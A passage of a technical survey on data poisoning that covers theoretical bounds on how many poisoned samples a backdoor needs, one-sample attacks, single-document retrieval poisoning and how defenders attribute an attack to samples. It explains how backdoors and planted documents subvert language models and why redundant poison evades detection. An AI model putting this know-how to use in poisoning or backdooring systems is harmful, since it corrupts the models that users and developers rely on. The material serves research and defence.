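The effects of data order are harder to explain with the simple model. When the poisoned samples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack needed more of them after a long stretch of clean training than after a short one. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean training had moved the model's weights to a point from which the backdoor is harder to learn, but they say they have no good explanation. Clean training after the poisoning also gradually erodes a backdoor, whereas it would leave the trigger weight in the simple model unchanged. In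 a real network, the trigger shares parameters with everything else the model does, so training on clean data can affect the backdoor indirectly.

### Triggers that clean data also contain

The claim that clean data do not dilute a backdoor has a formal counterpart. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied classifiers that can use more features than the clean data ever activate. The attacker's trigger switches on one of the unused features and leaves the others in use alone. The learner picks whichever classifier makes the fewest errors on the training set. Under these conditions they prove that, once there is enough clean data for the task itself, the backdoor works when the number of poisoned samples is at least on the order of

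$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will accept failure, $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky draw of samples, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the available classifiers are. The formula does not include the size of the clean set, so the poison rate can be as small as one likes.

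The theorem gives a sufficient number of poisoned samples, but fewer may also be enough, so it doesn't establish a critical number. This number grows with the flexibility of the classifiers, while larger language models have tended to need fewer poisoned samples. These findings don't conflict, because the theorem sets only an upper limit on how many samples the attacker needs. Manoj and Blum also show that if the data use few enough of the available dimensions, a trigger in a random direction will work, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data.

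Few triggers are completely absent from clean data, and a slight extension of the earlier example shows what happens otherwise. Let $b$ be the trigger weight that would fit the poisoned samples perfectly. Suppose the trigger feature also varies a little in the $N$ clean samples, unrelated to the correct output, with an average squared value of $v$. Any weight on it then adds errors to the clean predictions. Finally, let $\lambda$ stand for a fixed resistance to large weights, for example from a penalty on them. Minimising the total squared error gives

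$$w = b\,\frac{k}{k + Nv + \lambda}$$

The weight reaches half of $b$ when $k = Nv + \lambda$. If $v$ is zero, the critical number is $\lambda$, regardless of the amount of clean data. If $Nv$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the critical number grows in proportion to the amount of clean data, so success depends on the poison rate. A rare trigger can move from near the first case to the second as the clean data grow. With $\lambda = 20$ and $v$ equal to one in a million, the attack needs 21 poisoned samples for a million clean ones and 120 for a hundred million. If real training is at all like this, a count that is constant over a limited range of data sizes may not stay constant for much larger ones.

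*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) attributes a backdoor's success to the combination of the poison rate, the trigger's size and direction, and the distribution of the clean data. The best trigger points in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data lie entirely within a flat slice of the input space, a trigger that points out of the slice can be arbitrarily small and still work.

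In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a model in which clean data vary along the trigger's direction. The inputs form two bell-shaped clouds, one per class. The attacker shifts some inputs from one class along the trigger's direction and relabels them, and the size of the shift is the trigger's strength. For a linear classifier, success depends on the poison rate times the square of the trigger's strength. For a simple neuron whose learned feature lines up with the trigger, it depends on the poison rate times the fourth power of that strength. For the same success, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data must therefore make the trigger 10 times stronger against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the neuron.

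This mechanism explains why a network that learns its own features can pick up a weak trigger from a small share of the data. The paper presents it as consistent with the near-constant counts of poisoned samples in language models, but it supports that only in part. With a fixed trigger, success in the paper's model still falls when the poison rate falls. The calculation also assumes unlimited data, so it cannot give an absolute number of poisoned samples.

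### Forcing a model that clean data resist

Some theoretical results give thresholds that grow with the amount of clean data. These results concern attacks whose goal conflicts with what the model learns from the clean data, so they do not contradict the near-constant counts.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, considered an attacker who wants training to end in one particular model with parameters $\theta_p$. They worked with convex models, such as linear classifiers, for which training has no misleading local minima. The attacker may add any points but cannot remove clean ones. They prove that the number of poisoned points must be at least

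$$\sup_{\theta} \; \frac{L(\theta_p; D_c) - L(\theta; D_c) + N C \left( R(\theta_p) - R(\theta) \right)}{\sup_{x,y} \left( \ell(\theta; x,y) - \ell(\theta_p; x,y) \right) + C \left( R(\theta) - R(\theta_p) \right)}$$

The symbol $\sup$ means the largest possible value. $L$ is the total loss on the $N$ clean samples $D_c$, $\ell$ is the loss on a single point with input $x$ and label $y$, and $C$ times $R$ is a penalty on large parameters.

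The fraction compares the attacker's model with another model $\theta$. The numerator is how much worse the attacker's model fits the clean data than $\theta$ does, with the penalty included. The denominator is the most that one poisoned point can reduce this gap. With fewer poisoned points than the fraction, $\theta$ has the lower total loss, so training will not produce the attacker's model. The ratio $m/a$ has the same form, but its numerator is one input's margin instead of a gap over the whole data set.

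The clean loss in the numerator is a sum over all clean samples, so doubling the clean data doubles the bound if the attacker's model remains worse by the same average amount. A backdoor can avoid most of this increase because the backdoored model fits clean data as well as competing models do. The penalty may still raise the bound. The formula multiplies it by $N$ because training minimizes the average loss plus a fixed penalty. Under that rule, a backdoor that needs larger parameters would require more poisoned samples as the data grow, even if no clean sample contained the trigger.

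Suya and colleagues compared the bound with an attack that adds points one by one, each time choosing the one that most favours the target model over the current model. They attacked a linear classifier trained on 15,682 records to predict whether a person has a high income, and tried to make it label everyone in a chosen low-income group as high-income. For one group, the attack used 1,866 points and the bound was 1,667, so the attack was close to the best possible. For a classifier of handwritten digits and a target error of 5 per cent, the attack used 1,737 points, nearly twice the bound of 874.

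In the same income experiment, the attack made the classifier mislabel 97 per cent of the chosen group with about 1,490 points, which was 80 per cent of its total and fewer than the bound. This is a reason not to read the bound as a minimum for doing harm. Reaching one exact set of parameters takes more poisoned points than getting most of the effect the attacker wanted.

A similar gap appears in Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They start from the fact that training can stop at a model only if the average gradient there is zero. At the attacker's chosen parameters $w$, the clean data have an average gradient $g$ that pulls training away. The poisoned data must produce an opposite gradient that cancels it. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier for two classes, the ratio of poisoned to clean samples has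 to reach

$$\tau = \max\left\{ \frac{\langle w, g \rangle}{0.28},\; 0 \right\}$$

The term $\langle w, g \rangle$ measures how strongly the clean data pull against the target along the direction of $w$. The constant 0.28 is the most that a poisoned sample can pull back in that direction. A sample that the target model classifies with high confidence has almost no gradient, and one close to the decision boundary contributes little along $w$, so the pull is strongest in between. Below $\tau$, no set of poisoned samples can produce the target model.

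Least-squares regression, which fits numbers instead of classes, has no such limit if the attacker may use arbitrarily extreme values. One outlier can then produce as large a gradient as the attacker likes, so any poison rate above zero is enough. Even for logistic regression, the threshold is zero for targets where the clean data's gradient does not oppose the poison's along $w$. A backdoor in an unused feature comes close to this case, because the feature's weight does not change the clean predictions and the poison has almost no clean gradient to cancel.

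In neural networks, the corresponding condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues tested it with target models made by directly altering the parameters of trained ones. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, one target lowered accuracy on a ten-class photo set by 21.7 percentage points, and the threshold $\tau$ was 1.29, or 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. With only 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, their attack lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. The 1.29 comes from the two-class formula, which they found more informative. The threshold they prove for ten classes is about four times lower, but still far above 3 per cent. So the poison rate needed to reach the target model was a poor guide to the rate needed to cause serious damage.

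### The lethal dose conjecture

Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs at least $n$ clean samples to classify a given input correctly. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no method trained on $N$ samples can then guarantee a correct answer against more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. They assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove samples.

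A rough argument makes the ratio plausible. If $N/n$ of the $N$ samples are poisoned, a random selection of $n$ contains one poisoned sample on average, so even the smallest selection that is enough to learn the task is likely to include one. For a task that needs 500 samples and a training set of 50,000, the limit would be on the order of 100 poisoned samples, and it would double if the training set doubled.

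The relation has been proved in several simple cases. One is a task with $m$ possible inputs whose labels are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. The learner needs on the order of $m$ samples before its training data is likely to include a given input. In a training set of $N$ samples, that input appears about $N/m$ times, and an attacker who tampers with about that many samples can make its true label impossible to recover.

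A known defence suggests that the limit is nearly achievable. A developer can split the training set into $N/n$ separate parts, train a model on each and combine their predictions by vote. Each inserted or removed sample affects only one part, so an attacker must insert or remove on the order of $N/n$ samples to overturn a clear majority.

More clean data help in the memorisation case because they bring more correct copies of the input, all of which the attacker has to outweigh. But an input with a rare trigger has no correct copies in the clean data. Ordinary training is also not the most robust method available, so it can fail with far less poison than the conjecture allows for. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result by Gao and colleagues that a suitable defence could counter an attack if the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the training set. A constant 250 documents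 satisfies that condition, yet they backdoored every model that Souly and colleagues trained on them in the ordinary way.

### Damage without a threshold

General damage to a model can grow without any critical number. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's loss on clean text rises with the poison rate. For smooth models they derive

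$$\Delta(\gamma) \approx \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H^{-1} G H^{-1} g$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in clean loss and $\gamma$ is the poison rate. The vector $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and the clean data at the clean model's parameters. The matrices $H$ and $G$ describe how sharply the training loss and the evaluation loss curve upwards there.

A small amount of poison shifts the best parameters by a distance proportional to the poison rate. The clean model minimizes the loss on clean data, so near it that loss rises with the square of the distance. Doubling the poison rate therefore quadruples the damage. If poisoning 1 per cent of the data raised the loss by 0.01, poisoning 2 per cent would raise it by 0.04. Doubling the training set while keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed would halve the poison rate and dilute the damage to a quarter.

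The formula requires the loss to be mathematically smooth and the clean model to be at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. The language models that Halder and colleagues trained do not follow the formula. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poison rate, but the exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed during training and with model size. Halder and colleagues measured how well the models predicted clean text. They did not include a backdoor, and they used higher poison rates than is usual in backdoor research.

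Smooth models cannot produce a fractional exponent at such a minimum, so Halder and colleagues looked for a way to break the condition. They found one in heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Suppose that a learner limits the influence of extreme values at some cut-off. A higher cut-off keeps more of the clean signal but also gives the poison more influence. If the cut-off changes with the poison rate so as to balance the two, the damage grows as

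$$\gamma^{\,2p/(p+q)}$$

where $p$ describes how fast the loss of clean signal shrinks as the cut-off rises, and $q$ how fast the poison's influence grows. With $p$ and $q$ equal, doubling the poison rate would only double the damage. In language models, they suggest, the limited length of training acts as the cut-off, but they call this a modelling hypothesis.

A backdoor violates the original condition in a simpler way. If clean data never contain the trigger, changing the trigger weight does not change the clean loss. The bowl is flat in that direction, so the squared law does not apply there. Poisoned samples can therefore push the trigger weight past the margin while raising the average clean loss by only a tiny amount, which shrinks as the training set grows.

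## Attacks that succeed with one or a few samples

Some real attacks work with a single poisoned sample strong enough to overcome the clean margin. The known cases differ considerably in what the attacker must know and how strange the sample looks.

### A backdoor from one sample

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that one sample can implant a backdoor that works on every triggered input. Hoang (2024) had already shown that one sample can give an attacker full control of a linear regression, but that attacker had to know all the clean data to cancel its gradient exactly. Peinemann and colleagues' attacker knows none of the clean samples, but does know how many there are, the maximum length of an input vector, the range of the model's outputs, and the learning algorithm with its settings. To attack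 linear regression, they must also be able to query the trained model. For neural networks, they must also know an upper bound on how fast the output changes near the poisoned sample.

The attacker pays for this ignorance with a large sample. For a linear classifier, the poisoned sample points in a random direction, and its length $r$ must satisfy

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

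Here $n$ is the number of training samples, and $R$ is the largest norm of any clean sample. $C$ sets how heavily training weighs errors against a penalty on large weights. $\tau$ limits how closely any clean sample lines up with the random direction. It is small when inputs have many dimensions, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

The proof is by contradiction. The classifier gives each input a score, and a score above zero means the attacker's class. Training stops raising the score of a sample in that class once the score reaches 1. Suppose that training has finished and the poisoned sample still scores below 1. The sample then has its maximum influence on the classifier, which contributes $Cr^2$ to its own score. Each clean sample can lower that score by at most $C\tau Rr$, so all of them together can lower it by at most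 $Cn\tau Rr$. When $r$ satisfies the inequality, the difference is more than 1, which contradicts the assumption. The poisoned sample must therefore score at least 1. Clean inputs score between $-B$ and $B$, so adding $B$ times the poisoned sample to any of them raises its score to zero or above.

The required length grows with $n$, so clean data dilutes this attack, but the attacker can compensate by making the poisoned sample longer instead of adding more samples. For 50,000 colour photographs with 3,072 values each and a 1 per cent risk of failure, $\tau$ is about 0.09, and the poisoned sample must be more than four thousand times as long as the longest clean one. Pixel values have a maximum, so no real image file could hold such a sample.

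But if the attacker knows a direction in which the clean data have no component, such as a pixel that is always black, the length only has to exceed $1/\sqrt{C}$, whatever the size of the training set. A linear model poisoned in this way gives exactly the same outputs as a clean model on every clean input.

The theorem for neural networks covers fully connected networks, not language models. The networks must use ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, and have no constant offsets. Their layers must be very wide, and training must leave the weights close to their random starting values.

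Peinemann and colleagues also tested the attack on seven data sets with 1,000 to 50,000 training samples each. Five were for classification tasks: handwritten digits, small photographs, forest types, spam and phishing sites. The other two involved predicting a number, either the severity of Parkinson's symptoms or the age of a shellfish. In the classification tasks, one poisoned sample was enough to make the model assign the attacker's label to every test input containing the trigger. Performance on inputs without the trigger sometimes fell modestly.

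The poisoned samples could also be far smaller than the theorem requires. For the spam, photograph and Parkinson's data, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean one, although the trigger for the photographs was still about four times as long as the longest clean photograph. A sample of normal length can still look odd, because a random direction in image space looks like static. Peinemann and colleagues say they did not study whether a defender could detect the attack, and they leave outlier filters to future work.

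### One chosen input

A targeted attack has to overcome the margin of only one input, rather than those of nearly all inputs as a backdoor must. If the attacker controls the labels, a single mislabelled copy of the target can be enough, because a flexible model will memorise it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studied the harder case in which every label is correct.

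In one experiment, researchers took InceptionV3, an image classifier already trained on a large photo collection, and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. Reusing a trained model for a new task in this way is called transfer learning. The training set had 1,800 clean images and one poisoned image that looked ordinary to a person. The researchers ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target, and the model misclassified the target every time. Average accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 per cent. An earlier method by Koh and Liang, which also retrained only the last layer, had succeeded 57 per cent of the time on the same task.

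Shafahi and colleagues don't expect the attack to succeed every time in general. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poisoned one. The attacker also knew the network and had made the poisoned image nearly identical to the target in the features the last layer receives. Those features were frozen during training, so a layer that learned the poisoned image's label was likely to give the target the same label.

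The attack became much harder when Shafahi and colleagues continued training all layers of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A single poisoned image failed because the early layers adjusted until the poisoned image and the target no longer had similar features. With about 50 varied poisoned images, the attack succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time on one pair of classes, and the success rate rose steadily with the number of images.

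The two experiments used different networks and photographs, so the frozen features may not explain the whole difference. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) offer a closer comparison in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* They ran the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10 images with 1 per cent of the data poisoned. The attack succeeded in 22 per cent of trials when the features were frozen and 25 of the 2,500 images were poisoned. It succeeded in only 1.33 per cent when the network learned from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. But a different attack, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26 per cent of trials from scratch with the same number of images, so the outcome doesn't depend on the training method alone.

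These attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. Zhu (2019) points out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that clean-label attacks such as Poison Frogs had worked only for attackers with complete knowledge of the victim's model. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the 50-image attack, it succeeded 92 per cent of the time against the known network but less than 20 per cent against a different one. Mirroring the target image reduced success to 7 per cent. A poisoned sample can be very strong because the attacker has fitted it to one model and one image, but it loses much of its strength when either changes.

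### Three samples in three million

The same data and training method can have very different critical numbers for different goals. When Carlini and Terzis attacked their image-and-caption models, three poisoned samples among 3 million made the model put one chosen image into the attacker's class, one of a thousand, 40 per cent of the time. They needed around 300 to make the model put any image with a trigger patch into the attacker's class about 50 per cent of the time.

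This factor of a hundred fits the margin model only loosely. The poisoned samples include the chosen image with false captions, so the model can memorise it, whereas a backdoor has to work on images outside the training data. Training also went through the data 30 times, so three poisoned samples produced 90 exposures.

On a second data set, 15 poisoned samples among 15 million succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. Carlini and Terzis take this to mean that the larger set is not much harder to poison, but the attack used five times as many poisoned samples as on the first data set and succeeded half as often. Each figure comes from 32 models, so some of the gap could be chance. The additional clean data could also have made the attack harder, because a chosen photograph, unlike a rare trigger, resembles many clean samples that train the model towards the right answer.

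### One document in a retrieval system

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model information it didn't learn in training. When a user asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents and puts the closest matches into the model's input. An attacker who can add a document to the collection may change the answer without changing the model's parameters. Such a document is not a poisoned sample in the sense used so far, because no model trains on it.

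Early attacks of this kind used several documents per question. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports a 97 per cent success rate with five poisoned texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this attack works only if the poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. That threshold is also a critical number, but a small one, because fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer for most of the 50 questions they checked. Their own attack needs only one text per question because its wording influences the answer more than the correct texts do. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) also describe single-document attacks.

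How often a single poisoned document succeeds depends heavily on the system that reads it. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested four systems built on the same language model, with 921 questions and about 2.68 million passages. Among the questions that a system answered correctly without poison, one optimised document changed the answer to 81.9 per cent in a standard system that reads the ten best matches once. The figure was 43.8 per cent for a system that can search repeatedly, and 24.4 per cent for one that writes code to compare about 2,600 passages. Korn could not determine whether the last system did better because it reasoned differently or because it had far more clean text to compare with the poison.

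The standard system retrieved even an unoptimised false passage for about 61.5 per cent of questions. Among those it would otherwise have answered correctly, the passage changed the answer 49.3 per cent of the time. The millions of other passages matter little because the search discards them before the model answers. The model receives one poisoned passage in ten, a far higher share than in any of the pretraining experiments.

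A single poisoned page can be enough when nothing contradicts it, as a harmless case from February 2026 shows. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a page on his own website that declared him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Hardly anyone had searched for the topic, as Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out, so one page could easily dominate it.

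### When to search for a single sample

These results are consistent with the finding that 100 documents failed to backdoor a language model and 250 succeeded. Souly and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would work on any prompt, and they trained every layer from scratch. They also used text, which has no equivalent of a sample thousands of times longer than the rest, because a document can only contain tokens from a fixed vocabulary and developers commonly cap the size of each training step. Changing one of these conditions can greatly change the critical number. It rose from one to dozens when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers, and from a few to a few hundred when Carlini and Terzis attacked every triggered image instead of a chosen one. The critical number therefore depends on both the attack and the learner, and for some combinations it is one.

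When a single poisoned sample is responsible for an attack, its leave-one-out effect is the whole effect of the attack, so a defender can find it by testing samples one at a time. This search can take little compute. For the dog-and-fish classifier, a defender could remove each of the 1,801 images in turn and retrain only the last layer. In a retrieval system, a defender can remove each of the ten retrieved passages in turn and ask the question again, without retraining.

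However, the defender must measure the effect of removal on the right input. If the poison lies in a direction in which clean data have no component, removing it from a linear model's training set changes predictions only on triggered inputs. The search also fails if the attacker planted two samples and either is enough, because removing one leaves the attack intact even though the critical number is still one.

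## Why a single poisoned sample seems to contribute almost nothing

Many backdoors involve hundreds of poisoned samples. The leave-one-out effect of each sample can then be close to zero, either because there are too few other poisoned samples for the attack to work or because there are enough for it to work without that one.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a forest fire that can illustrate two ways in which removing one cause changes nothing. In very wet wood, a fire needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match. If someone drops a match but lightning never strikes, removing the match makes no difference because there would be no fire anyway. In dry wood, either one starts a fire, so if both happen, removing the match makes no difference because the lightning is enough.

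### The same attack at five sizes

Suppose that the success rate of an attack, written as a fraction, depends on the number $k$ of poisoned samples as follows:

$$\text{success}(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k-150)/15}}$$

This formula is an invented example, not a fit to any experiment. Attack success reaches one half at 150 poisoned samples, and the 15 controls how gradually it rises. Clean data have no effect in the formula.

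When the attacker plants 250 samples, the attack's success rate is 0.99873. Removing one of them and retraining lowers the rate to 0.99864, a drop of about 0.00009. Removing 100 samples leaves only 150 and lowers the rate by 0.50, far more than the 0.009 a defender would expect from multiplying the single-sample drop by 100.

| Poisoned samples | Success | Drop after removing one | Single drops added up | Drop after removing all |
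|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00008 | 0.004 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| 250 | 0.999 | 0.00009 | 0.02 | 0.999 |

Removing one poisoned sample has almost the same tiny effect whether there are 50 or 250. With 50, the attack hardly ever works anyway, and with 250, the other 249 are more than enough for it to work. Removing all the poisoned samples distinguishes the two cases, because it changes almost nothing in the first and ends the attack in the second.

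Adding up single effects can also give too high a total. With 150 samples, the individual drops in success add up to 2.5, although success was only 0.5 to begin with. Similarly, if wet wood needs both lightning and a match to burn, removing either one prevents the fire, so their effects add up to two fires instead of one. In dry wood, where either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so their effects add up to zero.

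The same sample can look harmless for both reasons, depending on the test. If a defender removes it from the full data, success falls by 0.00009, because the other poisoned samples are enough without it. If the defender adds it to a clean data set, success rises by about 0.000003, because there are no other poisoned samples for it to combine with.

A single sample is easiest to detect near the threshold, where removing one has about 190 times the effect it has with 250 samples. But training results also vary most there. Lelle found a spread between runs of 22 percentage points in the middle of the climb and 2 just above it. With the larger spread, a defender would need about 1,400 runs with the sample and 1,400 without it to make the drop of 0.017 twice its standard error. With the smaller spread, the defender would need more than 400,000 of each to do the same for the drop of 0.00009 with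 250 samples. Using the same starting values and batch order for both kinds of run could reduce these numbers.

### How much depends on the measure

As with the trigger weight earlier, the apparent effect of a single sample depends on the measure. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is $(k-150)/15$, so each removal lowers it by 1/15 and the single effects add up exactly. A defender could also measure the failure rate. Removing one of the 250 samples raises it from 0.127 to 0.136 per cent, a relative increase of 7 per cent.

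A tiny effect on the success rate therefore does not prove that the samples interact inside the model. But the neat result on the other scale comes from the invented formula, and real training may not follow it.

Redundancy can also hide samples from a graded measure. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, studied linear regression on data that contain $c$ identical copies of one sample. Removing all the copies changes a prediction more than removing one copy does, by a factor of

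$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

Here $h$ is the sample's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly its own label determines the model's prediction for it. With two or more copies, the factor is always greater than $c$. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09, it is 91. Removing one copy barely changes the prediction because the other nine still support it, so a defender who multiplied the effect of one removal by ten would underestimate the group effect by a factor of about nine.

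The factor grows without bound as $h$ approaches $1/c$. That happens when the copies are almost the only data about some feature, much as poisoned samples are almost the only data about a rare trigger. The proof covers only linear regression, though, and real poisoned samples are seldom identical.

This can happen even when the samples are not copies. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with a line fitted to five points. One point changes the slope more than any other when removed alone, but it is not in the most influential set of three. That set consists of the three leftmost points. None of them stands out when removed alone, but removing all three makes the line flat. This is called masking, because the effect of each point shows only once the other two are gone.

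### What "the responsible set" can mean

When no single sample makes a visible difference, the natural question is which set of samples is responsible, and it has several possible answers. In the example, we say the attack works if its success rate is at least 0.5.

The responsible set could mean all 250 poisoned samples that the attacker planted. This set is unique and is the right one to look for when tracing the attacker, but it includes many samples that the attack did not need.

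It could also be a smallest set that is enough to produce the behaviour when combined with the clean data. Any 150 of the 250 samples form such a set, so there are about $6 \times 10^{71}$ of them.

For a developer who wants to repair the model, the useful meaning is a smallest set whose removal stops the attack. Removing 100 samples leaves 150, which is just enough for the attack to work, so the developer must remove 101. Any 101 of the 250 poisoned samples will do, and there are about $9 \times 10^{71}$ ways to choose them. Two investigators could therefore return correct answers that share no samples.

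If adding poison never weakens the attack, removing a set stops the attack exactly when that set contains at least one sample from every sufficient set. In the example, any set of 101 samples must overlap every set of 150, because the two sizes add up to more than 250. Real poisoned samples differ in strength, and the smallest sets will tend to contain the strongest ones. This leaves fewer ties for the smallest set, but there may still be more than one.

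The number of samples that must be removed also depends on the cut-off chosen for the attack's success rate. After 101 samples are removed, the attack still succeeds 48 per cent of the time, and getting it below 1 per cent requires removing 169.

### Too many causes

The usual test for a cause in law is the "but-for" test, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have occurred but for A (Halpern, 2015, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*). The philosopher David Lewis based a well-known theory of causation on the same idea, that a cause makes a difference. The test has trouble with overdetermination, in which an effect has more causes than it needs. If several assassins shoot a victim at once, the victim would still have died if any one of them had not fired, so by this test none of them caused the death.

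According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought such cases were rare, involved only a handful of causes, and were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgements about them. But a poisoned data set can contain hundreds of redundant causes, and a defender can't set the case aside.

Lewis had another version of his theory for uncertain effects, in which something is a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. This doesn't help here, because the probability only falls from 0.99873 to 0.99864.

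Poisoned samples are more like voters than assassins, because no single one is enough. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss an election won by 11 votes to 0. No voter passes the but-for test. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. Chockler and Halpern count a voter as a cause if some such change would make the vote decisive. They define the voter's *degree of responsibility* as

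$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed. Each voter has a degree of 1/6 at 11–0, and each voter for the winner has a degree of 1 at 6–5.

For the attack with 250 poisoned samples, 100 others must be removed before a given sample becomes decisive, so its degree of responsibility is $1/(100+1)$, or about 0.0099. With 150 poisoned samples, each one is decisive and has a degree of 1. With 50, the degree is 0 because the attack fails, and nothing can cause an event that didn't happen. Clean samples in this example always have a degree of 0, so the measure distinguishes a redundant poisoned sample from a clean one.

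Chockler and Halpern also relate the measure to fault tolerance in engineering. If each component has a degree of 1/3 for some outcome, the system can survive the failure of any two. By the same reasoning, the backdoor can survive the loss of any 100 poisoned samples. An attacker who adds many more samples than the critical number makes the backdoor harder to remove by deleting samples, and makes each sample look less important.

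The calculation assumes the critical number is known, but an investigator might think it equally likely to be 150, 200 or 250. The expected degree is then the average of 1/101, 1/51 and 1, which is about 0.34. Nearly all of this comes from the case where the critical number is 250 and the attacker planted no spare samples.

The degree is also hard to compute in general. Finding it in the example requires finding $N+1$, the size of the smallest set that includes the sample and whose removal stops the attack. This is easy here only because all poisoned samples are interchangeable. In general causal models, even when every variable has just two values, deciding whether something is a cause at all is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case.

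Under Halpern's 2015 definition, a single sample is no longer a cause. An investigator may hold other facts as they actually were but may not imagine them changed, and so cannot suppose that 100 other samples are missing. A set of 101 samples is a cause, and each member is only "part of a cause". The definition picks out the smallest sets whose removal stops the attack. Halpern says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

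### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, gives each sample a share of the whole effect. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, apply it to training data. Imagine adding the training samples one at a time in a random order, retraining after each addition and recording how much success changes. A sample's Shapley value is the average change that it brings over all possible orders:

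$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples in the training set $D$, and $V(S)$ is the success rate after training on the set $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as $S$, so each size has equal weight.

In every order, the changes add up to success with all the data minus success with none, which is 0.9987 in the example. Clean samples change nothing, so they get zero. The 250 poisoned samples are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of 0.9987/250, or about 0.004. This is small, but about 46 times the leave-one-out effect.

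The leave-one-out effect covers only the case in which a sample comes last. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which it comes earlier. If the sample is among the first 100 poisoned samples to arrive, too few others are present for the attack to work, and if it is among the last 50, the attack already works. The sample falls in one of these positions in 60 per cent of the orders, but those orders supply about 7 per cent of its credit. About 76 per cent comes from the 24 per cent of orders in which it arrives between 121st and 180th.

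The Shapley value solves the problem of assigning credit. A sample that never changes the score gets no credit, interchangeable samples get equal credit, and the shares add up to the whole effect. Shares are also additive across scores, so a sample's share for two test inputs combined is the sum of its shares for each. According to *Data Banzhaf* (2022), only the Shapley value satisfies all four conditions.

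The Banzhaf value is a related average that gives equal weight to every subset, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size. A random subset contains about half of the poison, or 125 samples, which is close to the threshold, so each poisoned sample in the example has a Banzhaf value of about 0.009. If the attacker planted 1,000 samples, about half would still be far above the threshold, and each Banzhaf value would be less than a billionth, while each Shapley value would still be 0.001. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) counts the fact that duplicates can affect Banzhaf values less than Shapley values as an advantage, but it could be a serious weakness for a defender looking for highly redundant poison.

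Shapley values don't predict the effect of removing a group of samples. The values of 50 poisoned samples add up to 0.20, but removing those 50 lowers the attack's success by only 0.03, because the other 200 are still enough for it to work. The values also don't identify which 101 samples to remove, since every poisoned sample has the same value.

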